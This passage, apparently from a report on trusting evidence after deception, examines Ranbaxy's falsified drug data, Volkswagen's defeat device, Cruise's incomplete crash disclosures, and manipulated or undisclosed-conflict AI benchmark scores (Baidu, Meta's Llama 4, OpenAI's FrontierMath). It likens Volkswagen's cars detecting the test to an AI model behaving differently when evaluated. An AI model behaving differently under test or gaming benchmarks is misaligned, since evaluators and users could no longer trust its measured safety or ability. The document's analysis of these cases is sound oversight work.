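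The government also had help from inside the company. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) describes the role of Dinesh Thakur, who had set up a Ranbaxy office that oversaw drug development data. He left in 2005, filed a whistleblower suit in 2007 and received about $48.6 million from the settlement.

In February 2009 the FDA invoked the Application Integrity Policy only against applications that contained data from Paonta Sahib, including some for drugs that Ranbaxy made elsewhere.

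The 2007 audit checked 129 of the refrigerated samples and found every result within the permitted limits, although all 171 related reports had wrong dates. When the FDA invoked the policy, it had no evidence that the drugs on sale fell short of their specifications, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA takes regulatory action against Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant*. Ranbaxy stressed this in its reply.

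That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the audit came from Ranbaxy and a consultant it had hired, and a passing result from a refrigerated sample is less informative about tablets kept at room temperature. At least one correction also uncovered a real problem. Ranbaxy had reported a passing result for an impurity in a new drug, but the corrected figure was over the limit, and the company withdrew the type of packaging concerned.

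### The consent decree and the guilty plea

In January 2012 the Justice Department filed a consent decree against Ranbaxy, which is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. The department said in *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* that the company had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist. Ranbaxy accepted the decree without admitting or denying the allegations. In May 2013, however, it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $500 million to resolve claims that included false statements to the FDA, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. Its American subsidiary admitted, among other things, that it had been slow to tell the agency about failed tests on batches of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug.

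The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) turned the policy's recommendations into orders. Ranbaxy had to hire a data integrity expert with no other financial ties to the company. The expert had to interview current employees, try to reach former ones, and find out whether managers from the period of wrongdoing still had influence over data. An audit of every affected application followed. Ranbaxy paid for this work, which gave the expert a reason to please the company. But the expert had to report any dispute with Ranbaxy to the FDA within 15 days and could meet the agency without anyone from the company present.

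Ranbaxy generally had to withdraw any application that contained an untrue statement. Paonta Sahib applications were exempt if the expert certified that the company had replaced the false material before the FDA acted in February 2009. The company would also lose any application still unaudited after four years, and each new false statement could cost it up to $3 million. Gaffney (2012), in *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*, reported that the FDA had withdrawn 27 applications at the company's request by August 2012.

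Ranbaxy also had to create an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. The office's head could stop any of the company's plants from submitting an application to the FDA, and had to inform the agency after recommending that the company discipline someone or withdraw a filing. After the FDA declared its concerns about a plant resolved, an outside auditor would keep inspecting the plant's data for at least five years.

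Paonta Sahib was still on the FDA's list in August 2026, more than 17 years after the agency put it there. Ranbaxy no longer existed as a separate company, because Sun Pharma had completed its takeover in 2015.

### Approval of a drug from a distrusted company

On 30 November 2011, while the policy was in force, the FDA (2011) approved Ranbaxy's atorvastatin, the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. The approval was valuable because it gave Ranbaxy 180 days without competition from generic companies that had applied later.

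After the consent decree, Ranbaxy said that atorvastatin was unaffected because it made the drug at other plants, The Hospitalist reported. The FDA had approved production in New Jersey, but where the drug was made does not show whether the data behind it were reliable. As Pink Sheet pointed out, the application had originally relied on data from Paonta Sahib, and the 2009 action covered some drugs made in the United States because their applications relied on data from that plant.

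The agency may have reviewed the drug under its public-health exception or satisfied itself that Ranbaxy had replaced the suspect data. The decree does not specify which. It lists the atorvastatin application by number as not being an affected application, with no explanation. This made the drug hard for outsiders to judge, because a regulator that makes an exception for a distrusted company has to explain what evidence it relied on instead of the company's word.

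Suspending a distrusted company's application can hold up patients and competitors as well as the company. The generic company Mylan, whose subsidiary had applied to sell its own atorvastatin, worried that Ranbaxy's claim to 180 days of exclusivity would block it. Mylan sued in 2011, arguing that the FDA should enforce the policy if Ranbaxy's data were tainted. The court dismissed the case without deciding that point, according to Midpage (2011).

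Ranbaxy recalled some of its atorvastatin a year later because of possible glass particles. The FDA (2012) had received no reports of injury and considered the risk to patients extremely low. The recall resulted from a manufacturing failure and does not show that the data behind the approval were false.

Distrusting only one site makes sense if the cause is local, such as a laboratory manager who tells staff to backdate tests. Similarly, if Tessel's biology team had cheated, a reader might doubt its virology results but still believe its tests of hacking ability. The approach fails if the pressure to cheat comes from head office. Ranbaxy's later record suggests the 2009 boundary was too narrow. The FDA stopped the company's Mohali plant from making drugs for the American market in September 2013, and its Toansa plant in January 2014. The agency said staff at Toansa had kept retesting failed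 materials until they got acceptable results.

The consent decree allowed the FDA to bring another plant under its full terms after finding a violation there, and the Office of Data Reliability already had to audit applications from every plant. In effect, the agency applied its strictest treatment to the sites where it had proof of violations and lighter checks to the rest of the company. Regained trust can also be lost again, as happened at Mohali. The agency let the plant resume production under its new owner in 2017, then sent another non-compliance letter in 2023.

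The FDA did not always act on its own doubts. In 2007 and 2008, after its first warning about Paonta Sahib, it gave tentative approval to Ranbaxy's versions of esomeprazole, a stomach drug, and valganciclovir, an antiviral. Midpage's *Ranbaxy Laboratories Ltd. v. Burwell* (2015) notes that the agency's own policy was to require proper manufacturing standards first. Ranbaxy sued the agency over these approvals and lost, and the judge ruled that they had been clear errors. She also found that Ranbaxy had obstructed the FDA's inquiry and taken more than a year to hand over an audit report, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015).

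### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars presented regulators with a different problem. The official test gave accurate readings, but Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately built the cars to behave differently during the test than on the road. Vishwarupe and colleagues worry about the same gap in AI models, although a model may develop it without anyone intending it to.

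The standard American emissions test took place in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, which covered about 482,000 cars, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen's software detected the test by tracking steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car that follows the schedule exactly while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly on rollers. When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls fully. At other times it made them less effective, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that irritates the lungs and helps form smog.

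Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory results and its emissions on the road, though they weren't looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to measure what diesel cars emitted in real driving. They fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on American roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the standard in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it harder to blame the equipment or the idea of road testing for the Volkswagen results.

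Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the high emissions results, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board then tested updated cars and found that the recall had done little to reduce emissions. Like Ranbaxy's corrected records, the update didn't address the real cause, and outsiders learned this only by testing it.

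The regulators then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions of the earlier ones. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the earlier cars contained a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use.

### Tests that manufacturers could not prepare for

On 25 September 2015, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all car manufacturers that it might test any vehicle for defeat devices under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. These tests would be in addition to the standard ones and might delay certification. The agency did not publish the new driving schedules, because a manufacturer that knew them could program its cars to recognise them too.

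Volkswagen had to convince regulators that its repairs to existing cars would work. In January 2016 California rejected the company's first repair plan for its smaller diesel engines because it was too incomplete to evaluate. Under a settlement that a federal court approved that October, owners could sell their cars back to Volkswagen or keep them and wait for an approved repair. The company had to submit test results for each proposed repair, and the EPA and California ran their own tests in the laboratory and on the road. They approved the first repair in January 2017 and others later that year.

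Even the approved repairs did not bring the cars' emissions down to the original limit. The settlement set looser limits for repaired cars, and Volkswagen paid $2.7 billion into a fund to reduce nitrogen oxides from other sources. The agencies disclosed this compromise, so owners who chose the repair knew that it would make their cars much cleaner, but not as clean as Volkswagen had advertised.

### What the monitor checked

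Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and to accept an independent monitor for three years. Such a monitor is an outsider who reports to the authorities on whether a company is keeping its promises, and the company must pay the monitor and provide access to its offices. Volkswagen's monitor was Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general.

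Thompson's team examined how the company ran itself, including its compliance programme and its handling of internal reports of misconduct. His reports to prosecutors were confidential, but he also published annual reports as an auditor under a related civil settlement. In the first, in 2018, he described disagreements with Volkswagen over information it had withheld or blacked out, citing legal privilege and privacy. In September 2020 he certified that the company had designed and put in place a programme to prevent and detect fraud and breaches of environmental law.

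That certificate was evidence about Volkswagen's procedures but not about any particular car's emissions. The civil settlement addressed emissions separately by requiring road tests of new models with portable equipment. It also made the company separate the staff who certified its cars from those who developed them, since developers have an interest in their cars passing.

### Special treatment or harder tests for everyone

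The FDA concentrated its response on the firm it had caught. The EPA punished Volkswagen but also changed its tests for companies it had no particular reason to suspect. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software that raised emissions from about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The EPA credited the expanded testing with revealing the problem, and extra checks on Volkswagen alone would have missed it. Fiat Chrysler denied that it had set out to cheat and settled the civil case without admitting wrongdoing, but its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2022.

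A harder test for everyone also reduces the need to decide which companies are honest. Suppose a regulator required every developer to take the independent test from the worked example and ignored the developers' own results. A model that passed would have a 3.8 percent chance of being unsafe, whatever its developer had done before. With the developers' own tests, that chance ranged from 3.4 percent for a newcomer to 13.3 percent for a company whose failure outsiders had found.

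Honest companies face the same delays as everyone else, but they may benefit too, since passing a test that nobody can prepare for is worth more than passing one that a competitor has learned to cheat. But the approach depends on keeping the test unpredictable and on regulators having the staff and equipment to run it.

Harder tests also work only for things that an outsider can measure again. An engineer can fit equipment to a car and measure its emissions the same day. But if a company tested a tablet after nine months on the shelf instead of three, nobody can go back and run the three-month test, and repeating a twelve-month study takes another year. The FDA therefore had to find out who had written such records, whether they were true, and whether the same people were still in charge.

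## Cruise: an incomplete account of a robotaxi crash

Ranbaxy and Volkswagen gave regulators false evidence. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had accurate video of a serious crash and sent or showed it to some public bodies within a day. But its three main regulators did not learn in their first briefings that the car had dragged an injured woman along the street. Three weeks later, Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California.

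The three regulators had different powers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, investigates defects and oversees recalls. KQED reported that in August 2023 the CPUC had authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to operate driverless cars in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

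### What the car did

The most detailed account of the case is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. A Nissan, whose driver fled, hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her, too late to slow down much, and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

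Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision of this kind, but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this.

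The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, not because it had recognised a person underneath. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have kept going for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. To miss her entirely, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane. But an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise spent most of the next day telling people, truthfully, that another driver had caused the accident.

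### Who knew, and what they told the regulators

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in an internal chat channel with 77 members that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian under it. The dragging came up at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By then the staff also had a 45-second video of the dragging from nine of the car's cameras.

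Cruise's staff planned to show officials this video and answer any questions, but did not plan to point out the dragging themselves. The table lists what each group learned, based mainly on Quinn Emanuel's account.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When the audience got a fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | Asked for nothing further after the meeting |
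| NHTSA | Tried to play the full video, which cut out, and did not mention the dragging | Received the video that afternoon, but no written report that mentioned the dragging until Cruise filed its recall on 2 November |
| DMV | Says it played the full video, with interruptions; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Received the video on 13 October |
| CPUC | Described the crash by phone without the second movement; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | Received the video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned pulling over but not dragging |
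| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video several times and answered questions about the movement | Learned of it at the meeting |
| Reporters | Showed a shorter video and said the car had stopped immediately | Cruise published an account of the dragging on 24 October |

The preparations for the NHTSA meeting show that the omission was not simply due to ignorance. Notes from a planning session record a deputy general counsel's view that the second movement was the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. Nobody at NHTSA asked, probably because they had not seen the movement. A Cruise lawyer at the meeting later wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video file at 1:40 p.m.

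An hour later, Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. The report is supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended with the first impact. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted it and sent it for approval to a group that included the two lawyers just mentioned, who did know. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody pointed out that the draft left out the 20 feet of dragging. The ten-day report repeated this account and stated that there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging to the 30-day report after GM urged it to.

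The DMV was slower to find out because it didn't have the file. It later said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 10 October it asked for the complete footage. Three days later Cruise played officials a different, nine-minute video that left out footage from the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the original and received it the same day. At the next meeting, on 16 October, one of them accused Cruise of misleading them.

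It is still disputed whether the DMV saw footage of the dragging at the 3 October meeting. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that connection problems might well have kept officials from seeing the end. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive, and one of Cruise's participants agreed with the DMV's account. When Cruise met city officials that afternoon, the video played smoothly, and a fire department official immediately asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Two Cruise employees who were seeing the footage for the first time also noticed this. It is hard to believe that the DMV and highway patrol officials saw the same thing clearly and asked nothing, though some Cruise employees suggested that the officials had looked away in shock.

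Cruise treated reporters worse. Overnight, before its press staff knew about the dragging, they prepared a line saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Senior leaders learned about the dragging by 6:45 a.m. but decided not to change the company's public statement, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. The press staff kept giving reporters the false line that day. On 6 October, *Forbes* published a local politician's allegation that the car had dragged the woman.

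### One suspension, two reasons

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) took effect on 24 October and gave two grounds. The first was that the car had increased the risk of further injury by pulling over with a person underneath, which indicated that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond" safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information on 3 October by failing to disclose that movement.

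The California DMV also suspended Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver. It explained in the order that the omission was itself a danger because it hindered the DMV's ability to evaluate the cars "effectively and timely". A regulator that doesn't know about a fault can't decide whether to take the other cars off the road while the company repairs it.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension, though Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. To get its permits back, the company had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and account for its failure to share complete data at the start. The two grounds for the suspension needed different remedies, because new software could keep a car still after a crash but could not ensure that Cruise's lawyers would tell the DMV about the next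 crash.

On 26 October Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, which it described as a way to earn public trust (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In early November it recalled 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that it had written a software update that would have kept the car where it was on 2 October, and that it would install the update before any driverless car returned to the road.

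The recall covered one known fault, but NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The agency cited four incidents, two of which it knew about only from videos on social media.

### How much the two reviews prove

Quinn Emanuel started work the day after the suspension. Its lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Their best argument was that Cruise had given the full video to NHTSA and shown it to the city on the same day. Doing so would have made little sense if Cruise were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV, because those agencies talk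 to the DMV.

The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Several contractors who had been at the scene or had monitored the car remotely did not give interviews, and some had lost their jobs in Cruise's layoffs. Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The omission matters because GM pressed for the fuller 30-day report, so its staff evidently had a view on what Cruise should disclose.

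Some of the review's conclusions are better supported than others. The timeline of who knew what is strong evidence because a law firm has little reason to invent embarrassing messages about its own clients. A failed test reported by a distrusted developer is believable for the same reason. The finding about intent is weaker because it helped the clients and depended partly on the recollections of people with reason to remember events favorably. Two interviewees had also heard that a participant in the DMV meeting was relieved that officials hadn't noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel replied that this relief did not prove anyone had planned beforehand to hide it.

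Even on the firm's own account, the case is hard to classify as a failure of competence or of integrity. The bad connection was an accident, but Cruise chose to wait for regulators to ask about the "biggest issue" and to stay silent after the video had failed. A developer could do the same with a system card by publishing a thousand pages of test transcripts without pointing out the one that shows the model helping to make a weapon.

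Cruise also hired Exponent, for a narrower job. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, but its engineers also inspected the car and went through the recorded data frame by frame. Its main finding is credible because it identifies specific errors in Cruise's software and map. Its judgment that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too is more convenient for Cruise, but it rests on stated speeds and reaction times that other engineers can check. The public version of the report hides much of the technical detail, and Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems or culture. Its analysis can therefore support the claim that Cruise understood this crash, but not that its cars were ready to return to the road.

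### Three penalties for the missing facts

The CPUC objected to the 15 days Cruise took to provide a full account and to a blog post claiming the company had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). It offered to pay $75,000 and to report more data about collisions. In June 2024 the commission settled on $112,500, or $7,500 for each day of delay.

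In September 2024 Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA and a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. The order, which was to run for at least two years, required Cruise to submit a plan for meeting its reporting duties and to give the agency regular information about its fleet, including miles driven and whether the cars had a driver. Cruise also had to tell NHTSA about software changes that affected safety and meet its officials every quarter. This would let NHTSA compare later crash reports with information it already had, instead of relying on Cruise to decide which facts were relevant.

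In a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under this kind of agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to certain terms. For three years Cruise had to cooperate with the government, maintain a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

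That admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding that nobody had been shown to have misled regulators on purpose. The two may differ partly because they emphasised different statements. In its summary of the review, Cruise applied the finding to its oral briefings on 3 October, where the failed video offers an innocent explanation. The criminal case concerned the written report to NHTSA, and a connection problem cannot explain what that report left out. Sending the video an hour before the report did not make the report accurate, but it does make it unlikely that Cruise planned to hide the facts from NHTSA permanently.

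### The return that GM cut short

Vogt resigned in November 2023. By late January, 11 employees involved in briefing regulators had left, and Cruise had cut about a quarter of its staff and stopped its remaining test drives.

In April 2024 Cruise went back on the road in Phoenix with people driving the cars to collect map data. The next month it let the software drive there with a human ready to take over, and it later extended supervised driving to Dallas and Houston. In September it announced that it would return to two cities south of San Francisco, again starting with human drivers. Each stage gave Cruise a chance to find faults while someone in the car could still correct them. But a safety driver makes it harder to learn how a car behaves alone after a crash, and Cruise's car had failed in that situation in October 2023.

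On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, into which it had put more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and it moved the work into driver-assistance systems for private cars. Cruise had still not resumed driverless rides for the public, so its staged return ended before a regulator had to decide whether to trust it again. The year off the road surely weakened the case for funding Cruise, but GM did not cite the crash, and a robotaxi company can lose a great deal of money even if it hides nothing.

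### Whether candour would have kept the permits

The strongest evidence that it might have is how the DMV handled an earlier safety problem. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed and kept its permits. On the morning after the October crash, the DMV's director was still willing to visit Cruise's offices to discuss expansion.

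The timing of the suspension also suggests that candour mattered. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 11 days later. It may have needed the time to investigate, but if the car's behaviour had been its only concern, it's not obvious why it would have waited. During those 11 days, DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them. According to a third-hand account, which a political consultant passed to Cruise from someone in the governor's office, the DMV was angry because it believed it had not seen the whole video.

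However, the DMV's first ground did not depend on anything Cruise had said. If Cruise had briefed officials honestly, they would have learned within hours that hundreds of cars on public roads might drive on with someone underneath. NHTSA had the full video that afternoon, and it still opened an investigation and expressed concern that the car hadn't stayed stopped. Cruise would also have had to recall its cars even if it had been candid.

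Besides being candid, Cruise could have grounded its fleet. On 3 October its engineers and safety staff asked whether to do so until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. If Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging that morning and parked its driverless cars until it had repaired the software, the DMV would have had no misrepresentation to punish and less need for an emergency order. A temporary halt or a smaller fleet then seems more likely than an indefinite suspension, although nobody can know.

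In April 2025, California's DMV proposed rules that would give it more options short of suspending a company's whole permit. It could limit the company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. The rules would also require companies to report more about how their cars perform. Under the rules in force at the time of the October crash, Cruise had concluded that it did not need to send the DMV a written description of the crash, because it understood the form for doing so to apply only to cars on a testing permit.

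## Benchmark scores after broken rules or undisclosed ties: Baidu, Meta and OpenAI

Nobody needs a permit to publish a score on an AI benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. Universities, start-ups and research institutes run many of the best-known benchmarks, and they have none of the powers that the FDA used against Ranbaxy or the DMV used against Cruise. If a company breaks their rules, they can refuse its entries, tighten the rules or test its model themselves. The benchmarks in these cases measure how capable a model is, so the developers wanted high scores.

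### Baidu's extra submissions

In the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in image recognition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Teams trained their programs on labelled photographs, then submitted guesses for 100,000 others whose labels only the organisers had. The organisers' server returned an error rate, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. Each team could submit up to twice a week.

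The limit existed because every returned score reveals a little about the hidden labels. ImageNet (2015) said a team with extra submissions can enter many nearly identical programs and report whichever happens to do best, or use the scores to decide which ideas to develop further. Either way, the team fits its program to the test photographs, and the program will probably make more mistakes on new ones. Matthew Zeiler, who ran the image-recognition company Clarifai, said this was why organisers restrict access to a test set, according to Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015).

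In 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu claimed a record error rate of 4.58 percent. The Register (2015) lists Google at 4.8 percent and Microsoft at 4.94 percent, while BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* reverses those two figures. Baidu's lead was about 0.22 percentage points, or 220 photographs out of 100,000.

On 14 May the organisers noticed a problem. A Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times since late November, when the limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. It had submitted more than 40 times in one five-day period in March.

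Luck could explain much of Baidu's lead, but only under generous assumptions. If 200 programs all had a true error rate of 4.7 percent and made their mistakes independently, the lowest measured error rate would be about 0.18 percentage points below the average. Baidu's programs were probably similar and got many of the same photographs wrong, so luck would have helped less. Nobody can calculate how much the team gained by using the scores to guide its research.

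The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The press called this a disqualification, although the organisers worded it as a request. The request applied to the whole company. It also covered every task in the contest, because the tasks shared some images.

A ban like this protects the other teams and keeps the offender from building on what it learned, but it does not correct the disputed score. The organisers said they had to stay neutral and could not help any team interpret or review its results, so they did not estimate what Baidu's error rate would have been under the rules. They could have measured it with a new set of photographs.

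Baidu's explanation changed within days. Ren Wu, the team's leader, signed an apology that called the extra submissions a mistake and said the team had added a note to its research paper. After an internal inquiry, Baidu dismissed Wu and told staff that he had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". Even a per-person limit would not have allowed his five-member team the more than 40 submissions it made in five days, and the team would not have needed 30 accounts.

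If Baidu's account is right, this was an integrity failure that the first apology presented as a competence failure. Dismissing Wu removes the cause only if he alone was responsible, and the evidence for that came from Baidu, his employer.

### The Llama that Meta tested and the Llama it released

LMArena is a website where users ask two unnamed AI models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests. A developer can tune a model to please voters, even though the site has no answer key to leak.

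When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, according to the software developer Willison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not the version people could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that LMArena then added the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd, below several models that had been out for months.

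The site also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) noted that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The votes were real, so the 1417 rating was accurate for the experimental version, but Meta's customers couldn't get that model. A system card has the same problem if it describes one checkpoint of Tessel-4 while the company sells another.

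Meta had partly disclosed the difference by using the word "experimental" in its announcement. AiNews reported that a Meta spokesperson described the model as a "chat optimized version we experimented with", and Neowin reported that an executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also said it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion.

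A rule change like this applies to every company and doesn't require LMArena to decide whether Meta meant to mislead anyone, but it only affects later entries. Readers learned how good the released Maverick was within days because the model was free to download and LMArena tested it, but Baidu's rivals never got equivalent information.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that LMArena's ordinary practices also favoured a few large companies. The site let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds competing models. LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could submit more models, and that the paper contained errors.

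Private testing, which LMArena allowed, offers the same two advantages as Baidu's extra submissions. The first is luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead implies only a 53 percent chance of beating an equally good model, and it shrinks as users vote on the model after release. Luck can't explain a drop from 2nd place to 32nd. The second advantage lasts longer, because a developer that tries 27 styles learns what LMArena's voters like, and new votes from similar people won't show that the model is worse at other things. If developers published the number of versions they tested, readers could at least allow for both advantages.

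In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This charge is broader than LMArena's, which concerned a single leaderboard, and it conflicts with Meta's denial. LeCun had been senior enough to know, but he hadn't led the Llama 4 team, and he had left to start his own company. His statement makes selective reporting more likely but doesn't establish which scores were affected.

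Meta released a successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Outside testers could assess it without relying on Meta's figures. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67 points in its own index of coding ability, behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 70. Artificial Analysis treated Meta the same as its competitors, listing each model with its developer's own coding software (Muse Code for Meta).

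Meta's record has little bearing on a score like that, because the score does not depend on Meta's own claims. However, the score is for Muse Spark combined with Muse Code, and the model may perform differently with other software. One good result on an outsider's coding test also does not confirm what Meta publishes about the model's other abilities.

### The mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

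Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write original problems for it, with answers that a computer could check. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2 percent.

Most readers did not know that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath. OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025). Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it just before the o3 announcement. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

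The fuller account came after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not been informed. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In its clarification, Epoch conceded that the contract had never barred it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

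OpenAI had access to the answers, but that does not mean it used them. It had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train its models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used them to guide the development of o3. Readers had no way to check either assurance. A score of 25 percent would be impressive from a model that had never been exposed to the problems, but a model trained on the solutions could reach it with much less ability. Readers could not weigh that second possibility while the tie was undisclosed.

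In his apology, Besiroglu mistakenly wrote that a set of problems unseen by OpenAI let Epoch verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, then clarified that this set did not exist yet, as bruce pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum. Glazer also said that Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested o3 on such a set, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10 percent on Epoch's own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* offered two innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December, and Epoch had since changed the number of problems. OpenAI may also have let the model work for longer on each problem.

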